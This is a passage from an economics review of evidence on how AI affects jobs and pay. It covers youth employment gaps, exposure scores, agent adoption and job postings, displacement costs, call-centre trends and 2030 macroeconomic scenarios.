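This doesn't rule out an effect from AI. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still hire less because it expects to automate soon, or because its customers now use a model to do the work themselves, as a translation agency's clients can. Comparing adopters with non-adopters misses any effect common to both. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

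Studies of whole occupations find little change either. The latest analysis from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, published on October 14, 2026, found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In an earlier report, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Lab tracked how employment was divided among occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should have employed a shrinking share of workers, but the shares were broadly stable. The later review from Brookings adds that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast as it did after office computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

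Such a measure works well for detecting mass displacement but could easily miss a problem confined to beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. If about 12 jobs are missing for every 100 of these workers, the loss is less than 1.2% of total employment, and ordinary changes in the mix of jobs could hide it.

Broady and colleagues at the Chicago Fed compared occupations using a score of how well AI applies to them, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot. Employment and pay both grew in the high-scoring occupations between 2019 and 2024, which shows that an exposed occupation can still grow. But about three and a half of those five years came before ChatGPT, and an occupation's overall growth can hide losses among its youngest workers.

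### When a poor exposure score hides an effect

The economist Gad Levanon objects to how many researchers interpret such results. If an exposure score ranks the wrong occupations as most at risk, a study that uses it may find no effect even though AI is eliminating jobs. Exposure scores differ from one another, which gives his argument some support.

Suppose AI cuts employment by 10% in the occupations it threatens and has no effect elsewhere, but an exposure score puts a fifth of each group in the wrong one. The group labelled exposed then shrinks by 8% and the comparison group by 2%, so the study reports an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 10, which might not be statistically significant. A second error occurs when a score rates occupations the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them. If half of the exposed occupations shrink by 10% and the other half grow by 10%, their average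 change is zero.

Levanon compared two widely used exposure scores with employment growth in 29 groups of white-collar occupations from 2023 to 2025. A useful measure of displacement risk should have a clearly negative correlation with growth. The correlation was +0.05 for the score from *GPTs are GPTs* and +0.28 for an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, so the jobs that index rated as more exposed tended to grow faster.

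His own figures come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. He compares each occupation's growth with average growth in the industries that employ its workers, so that clerical work, for example, doesn't appear to be declining merely because clerks work in shrinking industries.

| Occupation | Growth per year, 2015–19 | Growth per year, 2023–25 |
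|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Operations managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |

Levanon's explanation is *codifiability*, which is how completely a job can be turned into a specified process whose result someone can verify. If a model takes over the codifiable parts of a record clerk's job, little is left. A manager would still have to judge, persuade and answer for the outcome.

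The explanation fits most of his table but is less well supported than his criticism of the scores. He found the pattern in the data first and named it afterwards, and he admits his account of the secretaries is a conjecture. Several of the declines began before generative AI, and a reader of his article points out that firms may have hired too many customer service and office staff between 2020 and 2022. Adjusting for industry can't separate declines that reverse this overhiring from declines caused by automation.

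The exposure scores are still useful, since the labels from *GPTs are GPTs* reveal a large gap among the youngest workers. They seem to be worse at predicting which whole occupations will shrink and which will grow. Levanon makes testable predictions about specific occupations. He expects employment to start falling within two or three years among claims adjusters, cost estimators, and specialists in pay and benefits, all of which are still growing or roughly flat.

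### Agents, job postings and missing jobs

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, November 2026) infers how exposed a company is to agents from its share price, without using occupational scores. The study uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. It counts a response as the work of an agent if the response ends with the model calling other software, for example to run code or open a file.

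For each American company, the researchers fit an equation to 26 weeks of data:

*share return* = *a* + *b* × (growth in agent use) + *c* × (return on the whole stock market)

The number *b* is the company's exposure, which is high if its share price tends to rise, beyond what the market explains, in weeks when people use agents much more. The idea is that investors collectively know something about which companies agents will change. The researchers then compared exposure with job advertisements at 1,784 listed companies.

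Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The researchers also measured exposure just before September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. Until then, growth in postings had not differed significantly between more and less exposed companies. Over the following six months, it was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure, equivalent to a company advertising about 950 jobs a month instead of 1,000.

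The decline was in non-senior jobs, and the result for senior jobs was not statistically significant. Advertisements for jobs that involve using AI tools also changed little. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict fewer postings once the researchers controlled for exposure to agents. The timing is consistent with an effect from agents, whose share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

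The weak point is the exposure measure, which rests on a few dozen weekly movements in a share price that also responds to other news. Borri and colleagues checked it against companies' reports and found that a one-standard-deviation increase made a later mention of AI agents 1.4 percentage points more likely, compared with an average of 5.5%. The relationship is real but loose. The industry results are also not what one would first expect from agents that replace office workers. Average exposure was highest in consumer durables and telecommunications, while the effect on postings was largest in health care, which had the lowest average exposure.

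As with software engineers, fewer job advertisements may only mean that fewer people are leaving their jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that since language models arrived, the rates at which people find jobs and switch employers have fallen more among highly exposed workers than among others, which suggests that exposed workers find it harder to get new jobs. Layoffs are rare, however. New claims for unemployment insurance were below 200,000 for a second consecutive week in September 2026 (Berger 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*).

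The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

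The fall of 700,000 was observed, but the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on how one extends the old trend. That shortfall is 4.5% after about seven years, so there are no missing jobs if annual white-collar employment growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower than before even without AI, for instance because the population is ageing. The estimate also has no comparison group, so it can't separate AI from other causes, such as the higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom that the researchers mention. Their figures on beginners are more specific. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

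### Whether pay has slowed

Employers who want to spend less on labour can also hold down pay. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, conclude in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) that employers have done this. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's observed-exposure index. These highly exposed occupations employ 5.8 million Americans.

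After 2023, real pay in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the others. This is the total difference between the earlier and later years, not an annual one. The difference was 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and statistically indistinguishable from zero among the highest-paid quarter. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment and infer that companies are capturing the gains from AI through lower pay instead of job cuts.

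That inference goes too far. Edlich and Slok's central estimate for employment is a fall of about 6%, almost the same as for pay, but it is imprecise, and the range compatible with it runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%. They found large and significant falls in employment in two subgroups, service occupations and the second-lowest quarter by pay. The largest fall in pay, 24.3% in service occupations, comes from a sample so small that they advise caution. They also acknowledge that the recovery from the pandemic may have affected the results.

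Apollo invests in companies and lends to them, so it has an interest in how markets judge AI. Its finding that firms can keep the gains from AI without dismissing anyone is encouraging for shareholders, although the report presents it as a warning about inequality. Independent researchers have found something similar. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure. The more exposed occupations had a 4.9% decline in pay, with no detectable change in employment.

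Both results rely on OEWS, the survey Levanon used, which may not be able to support them. Berger discusses exposure and wage growth as a question of the "proper usage" of this survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions against using it for comparisons over time, as Levanon acknowledges. The survey's figures for occupations within industries also pool three years of answers. If pay in an occupation fell by 9% and stayed there, a simple three-year average would show a fall of 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, so an analyst could mistake a sudden change for a slow one or date it wrongly. Changes in how occupations are defined make it harder still to compare years. The same warnings apply to Levanon's employment figures.

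Other sources show no general slowdown in pay. The Dallas Fed plotted wage growth since autumn 2022 against AI exposure for 205 occupations and found no relationship. In the most exposed tenth of industries, pay rose by 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, although among people who stayed with the same firm, those in more exposed jobs got somewhat smaller rises. Their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

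Average pay can also rise because there are fewer low-paid workers. Suppose a firm has ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000, an average of $75,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 11%, to about $83,300, without anyone getting a raise. Industry and occupation averages have this problem, but studies that follow the same people or compare the starting pay of similar recruits avoid it.

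### Where the findings fit together and where they conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different people, outcomes and periods.

| Study | People or firms | Outcome | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 at ADP's clients | Employment in exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% below peers |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | Unemployment | August 2026 | No significant rise |
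| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots | Earnings and hours | December 2024 | Effects above 2% ruled out |
| Broady and colleagues | Whole occupations | Employment and pay | 2024 | Growth |
| Borri and colleagues | Listed American companies | Job postings | Mid-2026 | Lower growth at exposed firms |
| Edlich and Slok | Whole occupations | Pay | 2025 | 6.7 points less growth |

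One explanation fits most of these rows. Firms have kept their experienced staff, who make up most of each occupation, but have hired fewer beginners for exposed work. Many of the young people they would have hired have found other jobs, so unemployment has hardly changed. Exposed workers also stay in their jobs because firms are dismissing and hiring few people.

This account doesn't show that AI caused these changes, and the evidence on causes conflicts. Borri and colleagues link the fall in postings to agents, which spread quickly only after September 2025. But the gap among young workers had already reached 15% in July 2025, when agents produced about 8% of OpenRouter's tokens. Agents can therefore explain little more than the last four points of the gap. Chatbots could explain the rest, but in Denmark the employers that adopted them were not the ones that held back from hiring young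 people. Remote work and weaker schooling remain plausible explanations for the earlier part of the gap.

Studies also disagree about pay. Azar and colleagues find that advertised pay fell by 8.7% in highly exposed occupations relative to those with low exposure, whereas Borri and colleagues find no decline in the pay that exposed companies advertise. The first study compares occupations and the second compares firms, so both could be right if pay is falling across an occupation regardless of which companies use agents. But the Dallas Fed also compared occupations and found no effect on pay, and no difference in the age groups or periods studied obviously explains the conflict.

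To determine whether AI caused the decline, researchers would need records that show whether each employer uses AI, whom it hires and how old those people are. ADP anonymizes its client firms, so researchers can't match them to information on AI use. They found that the decline among exposed young workers was about 19% in the states where people use Claude most and smallest in the states where they use it least. This pattern points towards AI, but it could also reflect differences between the states' economies. Statistics Denmark can already link a survey of AI use to every worker's job and pay. Extending Humlum and Vestergaard's study through 2026 would show whether employers that adopted agents cut their junior hiring more than those that didn't.

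## Estimating what displacement costs the workers affected

Individual workers can lose a great deal even when total employment hardly changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, the contract office cut 29 jobs, while its clients' savings supported 23 jobs elsewhere, for a net national loss of only six. But those 23 jobs might be in restaurants or building firms, and they might go to people who have never done contract work.

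Net figures also don't show how often people lose jobs in normal times. At the average rate from 1990 to 2011, American employers made about 9 million layoffs every quarter, according to Davis and von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). They add that many of these layoffs, perhaps most, cost the worker little. To estimate the harm, researchers have to identify people who lost a stable job for good and follow their earnings for years.

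### What workers lose after a mass layoff

The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), used Pennsylvania unemployment insurance records to follow the quarterly earnings of 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in both groups had worked for their employer since at least 1974. The stayers' earnings show roughly what the leavers would have earned if they had kept their jobs. This is a better baseline than the leavers' last pay, because they would probably have had raises.

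The records don't show why workers left, so Jacobson and colleagues looked separately at those who left firms whose employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. Most of these workers had probably lost their jobs. Six years after leaving, they still earned 25% less than expected, with little recovery after the third year. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years.

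Workers' earnings started to fall behind about three years before they lost their jobs, as temporary layoffs became more common. Comparing later pay only with pay in the year before the layoff would have made the estimated loss almost 50% smaller. The sample left out anyone who earned no wages in Pennsylvania for a whole calendar year, so most of the measured loss comes from lower earnings in later jobs, not from long unemployment.

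### Adding up ten years of lower pay

To compare a short, deep loss with a long, shallow one, economists convert both into a *present value*. A dollar lost in ten years counts for less than a dollar lost now, because a person could cover the later loss by investing a smaller sum today. If a worker loses *L* dollars a year for *n* years and the discount rate is *r*, the present value is

*PV* = *L* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) / *r*

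If a worker on $60,000 loses their job and then earns 15% less for ten years, the loss is $9,000 a year, or $90,000 in all. At a discount rate of 3%, its present value is $9,000 × 8.53, or about $77,000. The next table compares this with other outcomes and leaves out unemployment benefits and the raises the worker would have had.

| What happens after the job ends | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|
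| Three months without pay, then a job at the old pay | $15,000 |
| Six months without pay, then a job at the old pay | $29,000 |
| A year without pay, then a job at the old pay | $58,000 |
| A new job at once, at 15% less for ten years | $77,000 |
| Six months without pay, then 15% less for the rest of the ten years | $102,000 |
| A new job at once, at 15% less for twenty years | $134,000 |

A worker who finds a job at the old pay within a year loses less than one who immediately takes a job paying 15% less and stays at that pay. The second worker never appears in the unemployment figures, so workers in an occupation can suffer large losses while its unemployment rate stays low.

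Davis and von Wachter made the same kind of calculation with national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and who left when the firm made a lasting workforce cut of at least 30%. Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less than expected in the first year, and still about 10% less after 10 to 20 years. In recessions, the first-year loss was 39% and the long-term loss was 15% to 20%.

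Over 20 years, at a discount rate of 5%, the average loss was 1.7 years of the worker's former pay. It depended heavily on the unemployment rate in the year of the layoff. The last column applies these results to a worker earning $60,000.

| Unemployment rate | Loss, in years of former pay | Loss on a $60,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $64,000 |
| 5% to 5.9% | 1.56 | $94,000 |
| 6% to 6.9% | 1.58 | $95,000 |
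| 7% to 7.9% | 2.07 | $124,000 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169,000 |

Women in the same position lost an average of 1.5 years' pay. Davis and von Wachter also compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms, and found very similar losses. This comparison answers the possible objection that firms lay off people whose pay would have stagnated anyway.

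Displacement can also harm workers' health. Davis and von Wachter describe a study of men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. The men's death rates rose by up to 100% in the first years after they lost their jobs. If their death rates stayed higher for life, they would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. Davis and von Wachter consider this a very bad case, because the recession hit Pennsylvania unusually hard.

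### How far these results apply to AI

Office workers may lose less. Pennsylvania workers who left shrinking finance and service firms earned $2,530 a year less than expected five years later, compared with $11,200 for those who left firms in steel and other primary metals (in 1987 dollars). American unemployment is now about 4%, which corresponds to the lowest loss in the table above. Both studies also cover people with years of service at firms in serious trouble, whereas AI has so far been linked mainly to reduced hiring.

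Workers' losses also depend on where they find work next. Jacobson and colleagues found that manufacturing workers who stayed in manufacturing earned 18% to 20% less than expected, while those who had to leave it earned 38% less. A paralegal who loses a job when one law firm fails can usually apply to another. But if models take over paralegals' tasks at every firm, along with the work of legal secretaries and insurance clerks, most similar jobs disappear at the same time.

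Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for caution in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, because most evidence on job loss comes from local events that left related occupations intact. Low unemployment may also be a poor guide to these costs if exposed workers have trouble finding new jobs, as recent American data suggest. Unemployment can stay low because few people lose their jobs, even when those who do struggle to find another.

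Studies disagree about whether more educated workers lose more pay after displacement. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite one study that found workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20% of their pay and high-school dropouts only 3%, perhaps because the graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated. A 15% loss for ten years is therefore a reasonable middle assumption for an office worker, but an analyst should also try 5% and 30%, which give losses of about $26,000 and $154,000.

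### Which exposed workers could adapt

Manning, who helped write the 2023 exposure rule, and Aguirre scored 356 American occupations, which cover 95.9% of the workforce, for how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Their index of *adaptive capacity* has four parts:

- **Savings.** This is the median worker's wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances.
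- **Transferable skills.** Manning and Aguirre compare the skills and activities O\*NET lists for the occupation with those of every other occupation. Similarity counts for more if the other occupation is large or if the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to grow.
- **Local job density.** This is the number of workers per square mile, in all occupations, in the areas where people in the occupation work.
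- **Age.** A larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score.

They express each part in standard deviations from the average and give all four equal weight:

*adaptive capacity* = (*savings* + *skills* + *density* − *age*) / 4

They then rank the results from 0 to 1. If an occupation is one standard deviation above average in both savings and age, and average in skills and density, the higher savings and older workforce cancel out. Accountants and financial advisers, for example, rank only moderately among highly exposed occupations despite their savings, because they have specialised skills or an older workforce.

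Manning and Aguirre compared this index with exposure under the 2023 rule and found that more exposed occupations tend to have higher adaptive capacity (correlation of 0.5). The most exposed quarter of the workforce contains 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as marketing managers and financial analysts. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter least able to adapt.

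About five million of these 6.1 million are office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries, and most of the rest sell insurance or do clerical work for courts, payroll departments and government programmes. Manning and colleagues report that 86% of the group are women. The group makes up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerical workers. Interpreters and translators are more exposed than workers in any of these occupations, but their adaptive capacity is slightly too high for them to be included in the group.

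The reassuring result for professionals depends more on their savings than on their ability to change jobs. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people pay rent and search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence in their own review that savings lead to better-paid jobs. In one study, severance worth two months' pay lengthened job searches but did not meaningfully raise wages. A financial analyst with $100,000 in the bank may avoid hardship but still lose $77,000 in earnings.

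The skills measure may also overstate how easily professionals could change jobs. An analyst whose skills match those of many other analysts scores well, but a model that can do that analyst's job may be able to do theirs too. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that transformative AI could make whole sets of skills redundant. They also point out that an occupation's average hides differences between workers. A 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small company will probably find it harder to change jobs than a 30-year-old in San Francisco with the same title.

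### Call centres

Call centre employment can fall globally while growing in a country that depends on the work. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs estimated in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the eight most recent were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

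The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, but Revelio Labs also compared call-centre employment with other office employment in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT's release. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other office employment has kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring is an unlikely explanation.

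Growth in other office jobs has not helped people leaving call centres much. Of those in middle-income countries who moved to another job, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product) or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. These shares exclude anyone still looking for work and include people who left by choice, who probably did better than those who had to leave.

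The Philippine industry reports growth over part of the same period. Its trade association counted 1.68 million full-time workers in contact centres and related business services in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, and expects 1.73 million in 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers—group*). The association's president said this growth counters the common belief that AI displaces workers.

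Employment growth doesn't rule out job losses from AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without AI. The wider outsourcing industry has also lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but Punongbayan does not treat this as proof of harm from AI, because the old target required growth of 9.6% a year and the industry grew by only 3.7% in 2025. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also hold back hiring.

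The global and Philippine figures are compatible. Companies may be moving the remaining work from expensive countries to cheaper ones, perhaps with AI's help. Fortune cites a study which found that automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that lower language barriers also make labour easier to trade. The Philippine total also includes services such as accounting and human resources, and the association's 2025 count predates the steeper global fall.

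The 60,000 new jobs in the Philippines don't help an agent who loses a job in Ohio. If the work is moving abroad, the loss may be due as much to wages in Manila as to what a model can do. An analyst estimating the harm still has to count that agent, whatever the cause, and track what they earn afterward.

### Missing first jobs

Call centres have long been a way into formal office work in poorer countries, especially for women and young people. When such an industry shrinks, people who would otherwise have been hired also lose out. Irwin and Brown quote the researchers who estimated that 1.5 million American white-collar jobs are missing, who wrote that these workers are "not being hired in the first place". Layoff figures don't count these losses. Reduced hiring also explains most of the 19% employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs.

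A delayed start can cost almost as much as losing an established job. Suppose a graduate would have started at $50,000 with raises of 4% a year, but finds no such job for two years and earns $35,000 a year elsewhere. The graduate then starts at $50,000, two years late. Over the first ten years, the loss has a present value of about $61,000 at a 3% discount rate. Half of it comes after the graduate starts the $50,000 job, because every raise arrives two years late.

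This example assumes the graduate never catches up, though some will. But Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that people who enter the job market during a recession can earn less for years. Davis and von Wachter found that men displaced in their twenties lost 2.1 years of former pay on average, compared with 1.2 years for men in their thirties. Younger men had lower pay to begin with and more raises to lose. Manning and Aguirre's main index doesn't capture this risk, because its age measure counts only workers aged 55 or over as less adaptable.

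Fewer first jobs could also leave employers short of experienced staff. Beginners often learn by doing simple tasks that are useful to the firm. If the contract office needs only 55 of its 100 reviewers, and ten leave each year, it can reach that number in less than five years by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. But it would train no beginners in that time. When its senior reviewers retire, it will need people who can check a model's clause analysis, and other offices may have stopped training them too.

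Punongbayan proposes reorganising training around paid apprenticeships and supervised progression into harder work, with public money for courses that lead to actual vacancies. He would judge those courses by whether trainees find jobs, keep them and earn more. A language model could help with training, since customer support agents with an AI assistant learned faster. A trainee reviewer could practise on old contracts with known problems, which may teach more than summarising whatever arrives that week.

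Reorganising training is feasible, but someone has to pay for it. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $50,000 a year and used to produce $45,000 of routine work, so training had a net cost of $5,000. If a model can do the same work for $10,000, the trainee's routine output is worth only $10,000 to the firm, and the net cost of training rises to $40,000. A firm that pays this also risks losing the trained worker to a competitor that doesn't. Each firm may therefore train too few people, even if all of them would benefit from a larger supply of trained workers.

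### Students who choose another subject

Some students are already avoiding exposed work. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and by 18% over two years, based on data the National Student Clearinghouse collects from colleges. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose by 0.6% (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends*, 2026), so a general fall in student numbers can't explain the drop in computing.

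*Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) links the change in technology subjects to uncertainty about AI. That explanation is more convincing for undergraduates than for graduate students. Graduate computing programmes lost 27% of their students in two years, but the article also cites new limits on federal graduate loans, and the decline extends beyond computing. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025.

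Enrolment reflects students' expectations, which may be wrong. Total employment of software developers has held up, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects further growth, although beginners have found it harder to get hired. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030. If demand for developers is strong then, the students who stayed away will have missed well-paid careers, and employers will face a shortage like the one in radiology. If demand is weak, those students will have avoided years of study for jobs that no longer exist.

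Smaller classes will also make the employment data harder to interpret. From about 2030, fewer young people will have computing degrees, so fewer will work as developers even if employers want just as many. Researchers who track only the number of young developers could mistake this decline for displacement by AI. Starting salaries would help to tell the two apart, since they should rise if graduates are scarce and fall if employers no longer need graduates.

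## Judging who receives the gains

A new technology can raise total income enough to compensate everyone it harms, even if nobody actually compensates them. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Automation rarely qualifies, because some workers lose pay. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do.

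In the invented contract office, the model cuts the weekly cost of the same caseload from $200,000 to $117,400, a saving of $82,600. If clients buy no more reviews than before, 45.5 full-time jobs disappear. The example assumes that clients get the whole saving. If the displaced reviewers all find work at 15% less pay, they lose $13,650 a week in total, so the clients could cover that loss and keep almost $69,000. If none of them works again, they lose $91,000 a week, which is more than the clients gain. Whether the model passes the test therefore depends on whether the displaced reviewers find work and how much it pays.

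The test also gives every dollar equal weight, although $300 a week matters more to someone who has just lost a job than to a company with 200 leases.

### Where one saving can go

Clients are only one possible recipient. The table shows what could happen to the $82,600 if the office still employs the equivalent of 54.5 reviewers.

| Situation | Who gains | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Several offices compete for the same clients | Clients | A review costs 41% less |
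| Clients cannot easily leave this office | Owners | $82,600 a week more profit, before tax |
| The remaining reviewers bargain for half the saving | Reviewers | Weekly pay rises from $2,000 to about $2,760 |
| Only one company sells a good enough model | The model's supplier | It can charge up to $32.50 per task instead of $3 |
| The owners keep the saving and pay 21% tax on profits | The state | About $17,300 a week |

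Competition between offices pushes them to pass the saving on to clients, and competition between suppliers stops any one of them from charging $32.50. The reviewers' share depends on how easily the office could replace them. Dozens of their former colleagues know the work and need a job, which weakens the reviewers' bargaining position unless other employers are hiring.

The first recipient of the saving may also pass it on. A chain of shops that pays less for lease reviews can lower its prices, pay its staff more or keep the money. Working out who finally gains requires a model of the whole economy.

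### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built such a model for the United States, which Anthropic published in September. They divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, who make up 62.4% of the total, have management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI directly affects only their tasks, and everyone else feels its effects through the rest of the economy. The calculation has four steps:

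1. Multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by the share of that work people actually do with AI.
2. Multiply the result by the gain on each task and by labour's 60% share of income. This gives the rise in productivity.
3. Divide the work done with AI into automation and augmentation, and add any new tasks for people. When AI automates a task, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital, however small the saving.
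4. Estimate how fast firms build new capital such as data centres, how fast pay adjusts, and how long displaced workers take to find other jobs.

In the middle scenario, AI could affect 30% of tasks, and people use it for 40% of that work. It raises output per hour on each task by 57%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, mainly because firms also build more capital.

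| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain in output per hour on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The starting point comes from data. Records of Claude use and a Census Bureau survey of firms suggest that people did about 1.4% of the economy's work with AI in mid-2026. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The next table gives the results, with dollar figures from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

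| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Income from capital compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Pay in knowledge work compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other work compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
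| Knowledge jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Cheaper knowledge work raises pay in other occupations by increasing demand for their workers. If engineers can design buildings faster, for example, developers start more projects and compete for builders.

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a group earn no more than they would have without AI. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts modelled GDP without AI at $33.6 trillion, of which labour receives 60%, or about $20.1 trillion. In the extreme scenario, GDP is $44.4 trillion, but labour's share is only 45.2%, which is also about $20.1 trillion. Almost all of the extra $10.9 trillion goes to the owners of capital. Among workers, knowledge workers lose 31% of their combined pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount.

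Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring knowledge workers' income would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, or roughly $4 trillion a year, which is about as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together. By their estimate, everyone else would still be more than 20% better off, so the extreme scenario passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. The margin is smaller than it seems, because GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and a capital stock 56% larger needs more replacement. At the paper's 5% depreciation rate, the added replacement takes up about $3.3 trillion of the extra $10.9 trillion in GDP. The remaining gain is a little less than twice the knowledge workers' loss.

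### What the scenarios depend on

How workers and owners divide the gains depends heavily on how fast firms can build more capital. Owners of chips and data centres can charge high rents while these stay scarce, but if firms can quickly build more, competition lowers the rents and more of the gain goes to wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rent it earns. Under that assumption, average pay in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI. It would be 30.1% higher if capital were available without limit at its normal rent, and 9.2% lower if the stock grew by only 1% for each 1% rise in rent.

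One combination of their assumptions, which amounts to an economy-wide version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" technology, comes close to failing the compensation test. AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it automates 90% of the work it does and creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, and protecting knowledge workers' income would take 84% of the gain.

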